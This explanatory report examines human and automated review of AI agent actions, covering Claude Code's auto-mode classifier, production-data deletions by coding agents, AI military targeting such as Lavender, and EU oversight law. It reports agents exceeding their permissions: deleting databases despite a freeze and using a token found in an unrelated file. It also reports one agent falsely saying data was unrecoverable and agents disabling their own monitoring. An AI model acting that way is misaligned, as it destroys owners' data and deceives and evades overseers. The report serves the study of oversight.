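Claude Code can also write a plan and wait for approval before editing anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users see the plan when they are already thinking about what they want, and it describes the work in ordinary language. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, while the single-line command prompts most common in real products give them the least.

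A command can be hard to judge even for someone who reads it carefully, because its effect may depend on files that the prompt doesn't show. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for deleting old build files. The prompt would be identical in two projects, but in one the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, while in the other, whose settings file defines "clean" differently, it deletes the source code and its history.

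*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt had not explained what the command would do. Closer attention from users would not have helped much when the prompt lacked that explanation.

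Even so, many plan rejections probably concern software design rather than safety, and approving a plan doesn't determine which commands the agent will run. The first option on the approval screen switches the session to auto mode, which leaves most later commands to the classifier.

### How automated reviewers decide

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and had made it the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project go ahead without review. For the rest, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages:

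1. **A fast filter** answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. In tests it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones.
2. **A slower review** reconsiders whatever the filter blocked, this time with written reasoning. This cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose to 17%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might include hostile instructions.

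The 17% comes from 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not intend it to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic's current rules block many destructive commands, including the Terraform command that deleted Grigorev's database, unless the user names both the action and its target.

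OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a similar system. A sandbox limits what Codex can do on its own, and a second agent, in place of a human, reviews only the first agent's requests to go beyond those limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The second agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven, only three of which ended with a question to the user.

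Auto-review approves about 99% of the actions it examines, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. But it denied 90.3% of the overreaching actions that OpenAI created to test it. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could sometimes mislead it into approving commands, and they caution against treating it as a security guarantee.

Independent tests of auto mode are less favourable than Anthropic's own. Yan cites a benchmark called AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the request was deliberately ambiguous. Wu and colleagues tested whether reviewers could catch harm hidden in a tool that a harmless-looking command would run. Harm still occurred in 62.7% of these tasks under auto mode, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without approval. This reduction of only about one-eighth is close to the catch rate of Anthropic's human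 testers. The comparison is rough, because the unapproved agent ran in different software and the researchers used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier. However, the classifier is not given the contents of the tool, so a better model would not have seen them either.

Wu and colleagues propose running the command first in an isolated copy of the project with no network access, then showing an AI reviewer what it did. The system applies the changes if the reviewer approves and discards them otherwise. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with this method, using the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% of the tasks. Each dangerous task had a harmless twin with an identical request and command. The method wrongly blocked 2% of the twins, while a reviewer that read the conversation without seeing the command's effects blocked 61.8%.

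The method keeps an action reversible until after the review. It can't do this for an email or a payment, so the test copy had no network access. Wu and colleagues also warn that a tool might behave differently the second time it runs.

### Human review of production changes

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems customers depend on, even though its own testers caught so few dangerous commands. One reason is that when the classifier errs, it typically misjudges what the user consented to, and users know better than any classifier what they meant. They may also know which database is live. If they review only a few important actions, they should tire less, and a mistake in production is serious enough to justify the time.

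Some experienced users follow this advice. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks every action by hand when an agent is working on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before the agent posts code reviews to colleagues. Vorwerck's article is Anthropic marketing, so it isn't evidence that these manual checks catch much.

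The advice works only if careful users catch far more dangerous commands than the average tester did. Even early in a session, when fatigue should have been low, the testers caught only 17% of them. If a company replaced the classifier with reviewers like these for its riskiest changes, it would lose most of its protection. It would do better to keep the classifier, show human reviewers the likely effects in plain language, and plant occasional test commands to check that they are reading.

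### Whether an automated gate could become a reassurance

People's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a safeguard protects them. A third group in Yan's study set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked 39.6% of the unauthorised actions, compared with 59.6% for people asked to approve each action. Yet participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups.

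This group mostly wrote "ask" rules, and most of the unauthorised actions went ahead because participants then approved them. They approved 67% of the unauthorised actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan didn't test this explanation.

An automated gate could encourage similar confidence. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. The Nuro engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once and left one agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. He says only auto mode makes this kind of work possible.

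More unattended work means more chances for error, but the errors the classifier is good at catching would have to increase greatly to cancel its benefit. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier 116. Someone who switched from manual review would end up worse off only if the agent attempted nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. For harm hidden in a project's own tools, Wu and colleagues' results suggest that about 14% more attempts than with no gate at all could cancel the benefit. A user who trusts auto mode equally against both kinds of harm will be overconfident about the hidden kind.

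Vorwerck also treats denials in about 10% of one Gusto team's sessions as evidence that the classifier is effective. This is doubtful, because a denial rate is no better a measure of protection than an approval rate.

However, auto mode gives people who would otherwise use bypass mode a fairly good review where they would have had none. Since a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, this may be its largest benefit. Companies can also rerun the same tests whenever they change a classifier, which is much easier than testing millions of users.

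Willison responded by putting more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That protection wouldn't depend on a person or a classifier recognising a dangerous command in time.

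## Production data deleted by AI agents

In the best-documented deletions by AI agents, the destructive action usually wasn't sent to a reviewer, so better reviewers would have prevented few of them. The people involved often thought they had a safeguard, but it was only a written instruction, or it covered a different way of accessing the same data.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, which hosts software its users create. He had declared a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr says he also gave eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and almost 1,200 company profiles.

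The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and SaaStr says users had no way to enforce one on Replit's platform. The agent could reach customers' data because the app used one database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin had never imagined.

The agent then told him that he could not roll the database back, but this was false, and he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that an agent's report comes from the text in its context and is not an independent measurement of the system. The same caution applies to the agent's explanation that it had "panicked".

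Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was separating test and live databases "to prevent this categorically", NDTV reported. Replit also improved its restore function and announced a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that such a mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app gets its own live database, although users with some older databases have to create it themselves.

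### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway one deletion request. In nine seconds, the request deleted the live database and the backups that PocketOS could see.

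The agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. As the agent later quoted it, the rule covered only commands for git, a program that tracks changes to code, so software that enforced the rule exactly as written would still have allowed this deletion.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete storage. He complains that every Railway token has full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some that work only in one project and environment, but he admits that the company didn't make the choice obvious. Crane is still partly right, because none of the token levels Abdelwahab lists separates changing a domain from deleting a storage volume. Even a narrower token for the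 live system's domains could probably have deleted its data.

Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after someone deleted them from its dashboard, but it immediately deleted volumes when the request came through its API, the interface that programs use. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee pointed out to that customer that the immediate deletion was stated in the company's API documentation.

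Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. Railway (2026) announced that it would now also delay deletions through the API by 48 hours, and Abdelwahab says the company delays deleting backups too.

Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That might have prevented both the outage and the loss, but only if the owner read the message properly. A delay works even if nobody is paying attention when the deletion happens, as long as someone notices within two days, and Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes.

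### Amazon and Kiro

Four people told the Financial Times that Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of their account, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours.

Amazon blames "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption was brief, affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it was working with its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

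Both accounts could be true. The excess permissions explain why nothing stopped the deletion, but not why the agent chose to delete a live environment. An engineer with the same permissions might have looked for a less destructive fix. Neither side has published the instructions Kiro received, so outsiders can't tell how far the engineers had encouraged a drastic solution. Amazon now requires peer review for production access.

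### How the safeguards failed

These incidents and the deletion of Alexey Grigorev's course database involved four kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example | Could a more careful reviewer have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| No gate on the action | Railway's API carried out the deletion at once | No, because nobody saw a request |
| A rule that nothing enforced | Lemkin's freeze was a message to the agent | No, because the agent could still change the database |
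| Credentials broader than the task | PocketOS's domain token could delete storage, and Kiro had its operator's permissions | Only by checking the permissions beforehand |
| An approval that covered more than the approver understood | Grigorev accepted a proposal to remove duplicates, and the command removed the live system | Perhaps, by reading Terraform's list of what it would delete |

Several failures can occur together. PocketOS had the first three, and fixing either the token or the API would probably have saved its data.

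If three-quarters of wrong actions never reach a reviewer, even a perfect reviewer catches only 25% of them. We don't know the real proportion, because people write about spectacular failures and seldom about deletions that a gate prevented.

The supposed safeguards may also have made people less careful. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, and he complains that Cursor advertises "Destructive Guardrails" against this kind of damage. In the break-even formula, false confidence raises d, the loss of care, while c, the catch rate, stays at zero. However, Crane wrote this in anger the day after the deletion, and people easily overestimate how careful they would have been.

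### Deciding which actions reach a person

If an agent asks about everything, its user will soon stop reading the requests, so developers have to choose which actions deserve one. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft in which an agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. The developer gives each type of action one of three labels:

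| Label | Example | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | Asks the user |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | Has an AI model judge whether to ask the user |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | Carries out the action |

The middle label is necessary because one button may open a menu and another may place an order.

The most dangerous mistake is to label an action "never irreversible" when it can do permanent harm, because neither the model nor the user will then examine it. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume with curl, a general program for sending web requests. A developer might label such requests "never irreversible" because most of them only fetch information, and the deletion would then have run without review. Labelling them all "always irreversible" would have paused the deletion for approval, but every harmless request would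 have needed approval too.

Under the "maybe" label, the judge would have seen the word "volumeDelete" in the request, which is a strong hint. But the request identified the volume only by an ID number, so the judge couldn't have told from it whether the volume held live data or whether Railway would keep a copy. The same deletion was reversible from the dashboard but irreversible through the API, so a developer who knew only about the dashboard's 48-hour window could easily have chosen the wrong label. Railway later made the API deletion reversible too, so even a correct label can go out of date.

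A stricter judge isn't always safer. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions labelled "maybe", of which 20 are irreversible and wrong and the rest are harmless:

| Judge | Wrong actions sent to the user | Harmless actions sent to the user | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: misses 10% of wrong actions, flags 5% of harmless ones | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Strict: misses 5% of wrong actions, flags 20% of harmless ones | 19 | 196 | 215 |

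The strict judge sends the user one more wrong action and 147 more harmless ones. If the extra requests make the user just 6% less likely to recognise a wrong action, the user stops fewer of them under the strict judge (19 × 0.94 < 18). Among Anthropic's testers, this likelihood fell by far more than 6% over a long session, though fatigue may explain only part of the drop.

Developers could also let an agent skip approval once it has a good record. Jarmak accepts this for some actions but argues that a person should always approve irreversible ones that could do widespread damage. Hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace credentials. Even a record of the same kind of action may be too short to show that the agent is safe. An agent that wrongly deletes live data in 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of completing 300 attempts without a mistake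 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), and few companies would want to run that many trials on live data.

### Gates with a way around them

Labels are useless if an action can bypass the approval gate. Jarmak built an approval queue to hold decisions an agent was not allowed to make, and an audit later found ways around it. Some scripts continued without approval when a required component was missing. The system also failed to validate the commands it built, which made it less certain that what ran was what a person had approved.

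The queue could show an approval for an action that had bypassed the person, so someone inspecting the design or the records would have seen a cautious system. In another of Jarmak's projects, a gate was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault. The gate stopped working when one program was missing, but that project's documentation disclosed the weakness.

A gate can instead fail closed, meaning that work stops if a component is missing. This is safer for irreversible actions, but a minor fault can then block every action that must pass through the gate, and staff may be tempted to build a bypass.

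Jarmak recommends testing a gate in an isolated environment by removing each component in turn. The tester rejects an action and checks that it can't be carried out by any route, then alters an approved command and checks that the system asks for approval again. Unlike planted errors, which measure whether reviewers pay attention, this test measures whether their decisions have any effect. Jarmak's examples come from a single author's systems, so they can't show how often gates fail in this way.

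Jarmak also borrows four conditions for effective oversight from an earlier framework, and two of them help explain the deletions. Reviewers need causal power (the ability to stop the action) and epistemic access (the information to judge it). Lemkin told the agent to stop but had no way to force it to. Grigorev could have stopped his agent but didn't know it was using the old file.

Agents may also interfere with the safeguards themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

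### Making deletions harmless or reversible

**Narrow credentials.** Jarmak recommends giving agents read-only access by default. An agent investigating a failed software release could then read the logs and propose a repair, but to make the repair it would need a temporary credential valid for one change to one service. Setting up these permissions takes time, and too many requests for extra access bring back approval fatigue. Read access can also be too narrow. Jarmak cites one organisation whose agents had such limited permissions that they made decisions after seeing only part of the system.

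The restriction also has to cover every credential the agent can find. PocketOS's agent found powerful credentials in a file.

An agent that works only on a test copy of a system can't damage the original, but someone has to pay for the copy and keep it matched to the original. When a Replit user publishes an app, the platform carries over changes to the database's tables but not its functions or triggers, so the live version can differ from the one the agent tested. Grigorev put two projects into one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

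Separation also fails if the agent can reach both systems. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test one. Backups saved only some of the data.

**Delayed deletion.** Abdelwahab says Railway aims to put the point of no return as far as possible from a single click. The company has to store unwanted data for two more days, and the delay can confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer, meirelon, saw deleted volumes still listed, assumed the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. The delay also covers only whole volumes. It wouldn't have helped Lemkin, whose agent deleted records inside a database but not the database itself.

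Jarmak argues that no credential available to an agent should be able to delete or alter a backup, or shorten the time the company keeps it. The owner also needs to know that the backup works. Grigorev now has a program that builds a new database from the backup every night, checks that it can answer a query, and then switches the database off so that he pays only for storage. Faster support from AWS adds about 10% to his bill. Restoring a working backup still loses whatever has changed since the last copy, which in Crane's case was three months of bookings.

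With these limits, fewer deletions are irreversible, so a person can spend more time reviewing each one that remains. But the limits can't undo a sent email or a leaked file, and an agent with read-only access can still disclose anything it reads. Companies that let agents send information outside still have to block some of those actions or rely on someone to check them first.

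## Human approval of military targets chosen by AI

Nobody can undo an air strike that kills the wrong person, so a safeguard has to work before the strike. When software proposes the targets, that safeguard is usually a person who approves them. Israeli intelligence officers have said that this approval often took about 20 seconds in Gaza.

### From data to strike

The officers were describing Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to pick out suspected militants. Yuval Abraham, a journalist in Jerusalem, reported their accounts for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. His investigation, Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, and later coverage suggest that a strike on a person took roughly five steps:

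1. Lavender rated how suspicious people in Gaza looked, based on intelligence about them, and marked some as militants.
2. An officer accepted or rejected each name.
3. A second program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the accepted targets and alerted the military when they went home.
4. Officers estimated how many civilians a strike would kill and compared that with the number allowed.
5. A commander approved the strike.

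A separate system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to bomb. The Conversation cites a report that it generated targets "almost automatically".

People could stop a strike at three of these steps, but the later checks relied on the earlier ones. A commander who asks whether killing a militant is worth the expected civilian deaths has already assumed that the man is a militant. Federal judges in capital cases were in a similar position when they had to accept facts that a state judge may never have examined.

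### Twenty seconds per name

Democracy Now! reports that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. An extract from the investigation in Longreads (2024) says that early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists. They didn't have to check why it had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One source said officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure he was male.

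The investigation put Lavender's error rate at 10%, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). At that rate, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 people marked by mistake, though being on the list didn't always lead to a strike.

A quick check can be useful if it tests for the likely error, as when a surgical team confirms a patient's name. But checking that a target is male catches only the women the system marked by mistake, so a man who shares a militant's name will pass.

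At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the review would take that officer about 18 years. A serious check would have needed many more reviewers or a much shorter list.

### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces, the IDF, rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian newspaper.

| Question | Officers' testimony, as reported | IDF statement |
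|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | An AI system that marks people as suspected militants | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people cleared for attack |
| Who checks the names? | Officers, often for about 20 seconds | Analysts, who must examine each target independently |
| How many civilian deaths are acceptable? | Up to 15 or 20 for a low-level militant | Commanders assess each strike individually |

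The two sides contradict each other on the first question. The IDF denies using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, though in November 2023 it had acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to the AI Incident Database. That acknowledgment doesn't settle the question, because the phrase could refer to the Gospel.

On the second question, the IDF and the officers could both be telling the truth, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they and their colleagues did. *The Illusion of Heightened Standards* found a similar gap between rules and practice in American courts, which often cited a stricter standard without applying it.

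RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems. The researchers in Harris County could compare signed findings with prosecutors' drafts. A comparable audit of Lavender would need records of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected.

### Decisions made before the approval

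Even a careful officer works within rules that someone else has set. Before the war, the army limited such strikes to senior operatives it had vetted, according to Fortune (2024). An Israeli intelligence database later listed 34,973 Hamas operatives, about 750 of them senior, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation from August 2025. Extending the rule from senior operatives to all of them would multiply the possible targets by about 47. The IDF argues that any member of an armed group is a lawful target, so the additional strikes aren't necessarily wrong, but each one is another chance to make a mistake.

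The number of civilian deaths allowed may matter even more. +972 Magazine reports that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army authorised killing up to 20 civilians in a strike on a junior operative and more than 100 in an attempt to kill one senior commander.

Suppose software proposes 100 strikes on the homes of junior militants. Forty would kill two civilians each, 40 would kill eight each, and 20 would kill 18 each. A reviewer who predicts these deaths perfectly and follows the rules gets very different results depending on the limit:

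| Civilian deaths allowed per strike | Strikes approved | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 80 |
| 10 | 80 | 400 |
| 20 | 100 | 760 |

Suppose 10 of the 100 strikes, spread evenly across the three groups, are aimed at the wrong man. With the limit at 20, a perfect identity check would save those 10 men and about 76 people near them. Lowering the limit to 5 would save 680 civilians, even if the review did not improve.

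Commanders can also reward speed. Three sources told +972 Magazine that Yossi Sariel, then head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, measured success with a "war dashboard", a daily count of militants killed that he shared with subordinates. An officer who rejected a doubtful target would have added nothing to that count.

The count of militants killed was unreliable. One intelligence source said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". In Rafah, a battalion killed about 100 people and recorded them as terrorists, but one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. Ground troops carried out those killings, but if soldiers also record civilians killed in air strikes as militants, the military can't learn how many errors its reviewers miss.

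By May 2025, the intelligence database listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead, and Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths in all. The investigation concluded that at least 83% of the dead were civilians, or about five for every militant. The true share could be lower, because the database left out fighters whom the army couldn't name, or higher, because the ministry probably undercounted deaths. The army didn't dispute the findings in its first statement, but later called the figures incorrect.

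These figures don't isolate the effect of Lavender, since ground troops and other strikes also killed many people. But the reported limit was 20 civilian deaths per militant, so the army could have reached a ratio of five to one even if every strike had followed the rules.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), that was ten times as many as it could process before it had the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from Palantir.

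A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but we can't tell from this how long each review took, because many teams may have worked at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before. If 20 teams had worked around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Congress doesn't seem to know either. When asked whether a person always approves strikes, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it" (NOTUS, *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*).

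Early in the campaign, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed at least 175 people, mostly children. Pentagon investigators preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible, according to a New York Times report that Common Dreams summarises. Officials have not publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If so, the safeguard had revealed the problem and the commanders went ahead anyway, so a longer review might not have helped.

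### Accuracy and accountability

Defenders can reasonably argue that these systems might save lives, because human analysts also misidentify people and a program that compares more sources could catch some of their mistakes. RUSI, a British defence think tank, accepts that AI could improve targeting but concludes that in Gaza the Israeli military used it more for speed than for accuracy.

In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, and only 30% of the time in snow, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. An analyst who accepted its answers would have done worse than one working alone. Newer versions are probably better. But if software halves the error rate and allows ten times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes still rises fivefold.

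Human review could reduce that number if officers noticed the errors. Just Security warns that automation bias may lead them to defer to the software, especially under time pressure. The evidence that this happens in real targeting is mostly testimony, such as the accounts of Lavender. The testers in Anthropic's coding experiment missed most dangerous commands, especially late in a session. Officers may do much better, because they have relevant training and know that lives are at stake. An army could test this by planting known civilians among the proposed targets in an exercise and counting how many its officers reject.

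Software may also make the decision feel less personal. One Israeli officer said the system "made it easier" to carry out many strikes, according to The Conversation, though one remark isn't enough to establish how common this is in the military. Some capital jurors found similar relief in believing that the law or a judge was responsible for the sentence.

Defenders also point out that commanders remain legally responsible for their strikes. The IDF says commanders judge whether expected civilian deaths are excessive using "all the information available to them before the strike", rather than the strike's results. This standard is fair to a commander who made a reasonable decision with limited information. But if raw intelligence that nobody opened doesn't count as available, commanders have less reason to review it carefully.

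### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It relies on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has no agreed definition, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

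The directive requires an additional review by senior officials before anyone develops a sufficiently autonomous weapon, but it doesn't ban any type of weapon, according to Lawfare. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that a 2023 revision left the core of the policy unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the revision's additional design constraints and review requirements but criticised some of its new definitions.

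The revision also made the review procedure clearer. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense (2023) that this was meant to give "a green light to commanders and project managers", since they would know which requirements they had to meet. Encouraging them this way would raise g, the growth in attempted actions in the break-even formula. A clearer review could still be worth having if it stopped enough bad designs.

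As of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the review, according to Breaking Defense. The review had therefore not rejected any, though it may have discouraged companies from proposing weapons that would trigger it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

A larger gap is that the directive focuses on weapons, while Lavender and Maven affect decisions before anyone fires one. An ordinary bomb dropped by a pilot isn't an autonomous weapon, even if software selected the house it was dropped on.

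Even when the policy clearly applies, an approval can become outdated. Tan imagines a commander who sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones then attack the tanks in a way that breaks the laws of war.

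In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quoted the order's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" when he wrote to the Pentagon about the risks. The Pentagon was still working on the update in July. An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or revise such directives without Congress.

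Some legislators want firmer rules. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would require human oversight or approval and make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Independent verification is useful because a reviewer who sees only the software's data is likely to repeat its mistakes. A Senate bill from Elissa Slotkin would test results, not just whether someone gave approval, by requiring AI systems used for lethal force to make no more errors than trained human operators.

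Just Security notes that the Senate bills don't specify how much time and information a reviewer needs. Witnesses raised the same problem at a congressional hearing in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### What Trump and Xi agreed

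In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and China's President Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement both broadly, as covering "any military decisions", and more narrowly, as meaning that "no major military operation" should begin without a human.

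A president could satisfy the narrower version by approving a bombing campaign once, even if software then chose every target. The broader version would require a person to be involved in each decision, but spending 20 seconds checking that a target is male would count as involvement. Lavender, as the officers described it, would comply with both versions.

According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Two months earlier, China and the United States had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The channel could help them avoid retaliating over an accident. A more detailed rule on targeting could specify who must approve a strike and what they must check,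 but it would be hard to enforce because neither country is likely to let the other watch its officers at work.

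## Laws that require a human to review AI decisions

Civilian software also helps make decisions that can change someone's life, such as who gets a job or a loan and whom the police visit. Lawmakers have mostly responded as armies have, by requiring a person to be involved. The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't cover military systems, describes that person's role in some detail but sets no standard for how many errors the person has to catch.

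### What Article 14 requires

The Act's human oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

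- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

A reviewer could have all five abilities and still approve every wrong decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that "effective" oversight is still hard to define, as is how well a reviewer must understand a system. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the bias directly.

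The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each missed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 4%, though the same lookalikes would probably fool both. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation, if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

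Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the amendment took effect six days before the deadline. Article 14 will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Its wording did not change.

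### When a decision is "solely automated"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. When an exception applies, people can usually still ask for a human to intervene.

A company could try to avoid this rule by paying someone to approve whatever the software recommends. Britain's data protection regulator has said that Article 22 still applies to rubber-stamped decisions, as Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*.

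Courts have also examined whether human involvement is more than a formality. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on the case of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone credit after receiving their score from Schufa, a German credit agency. Schufa argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

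*Better together* traces the link in EU law between fairness and human intervention to the Schufa case and a 2022 ruling on air passenger data. In the 2022 case, the court required a person to check each automated match before the authorities acted on it. Such checks had found that at least five out of six people matched in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. Human review was clearly removing many errors, though the figure doesn't measure how many reviewers missed.

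### Green's case against relying on reviewers

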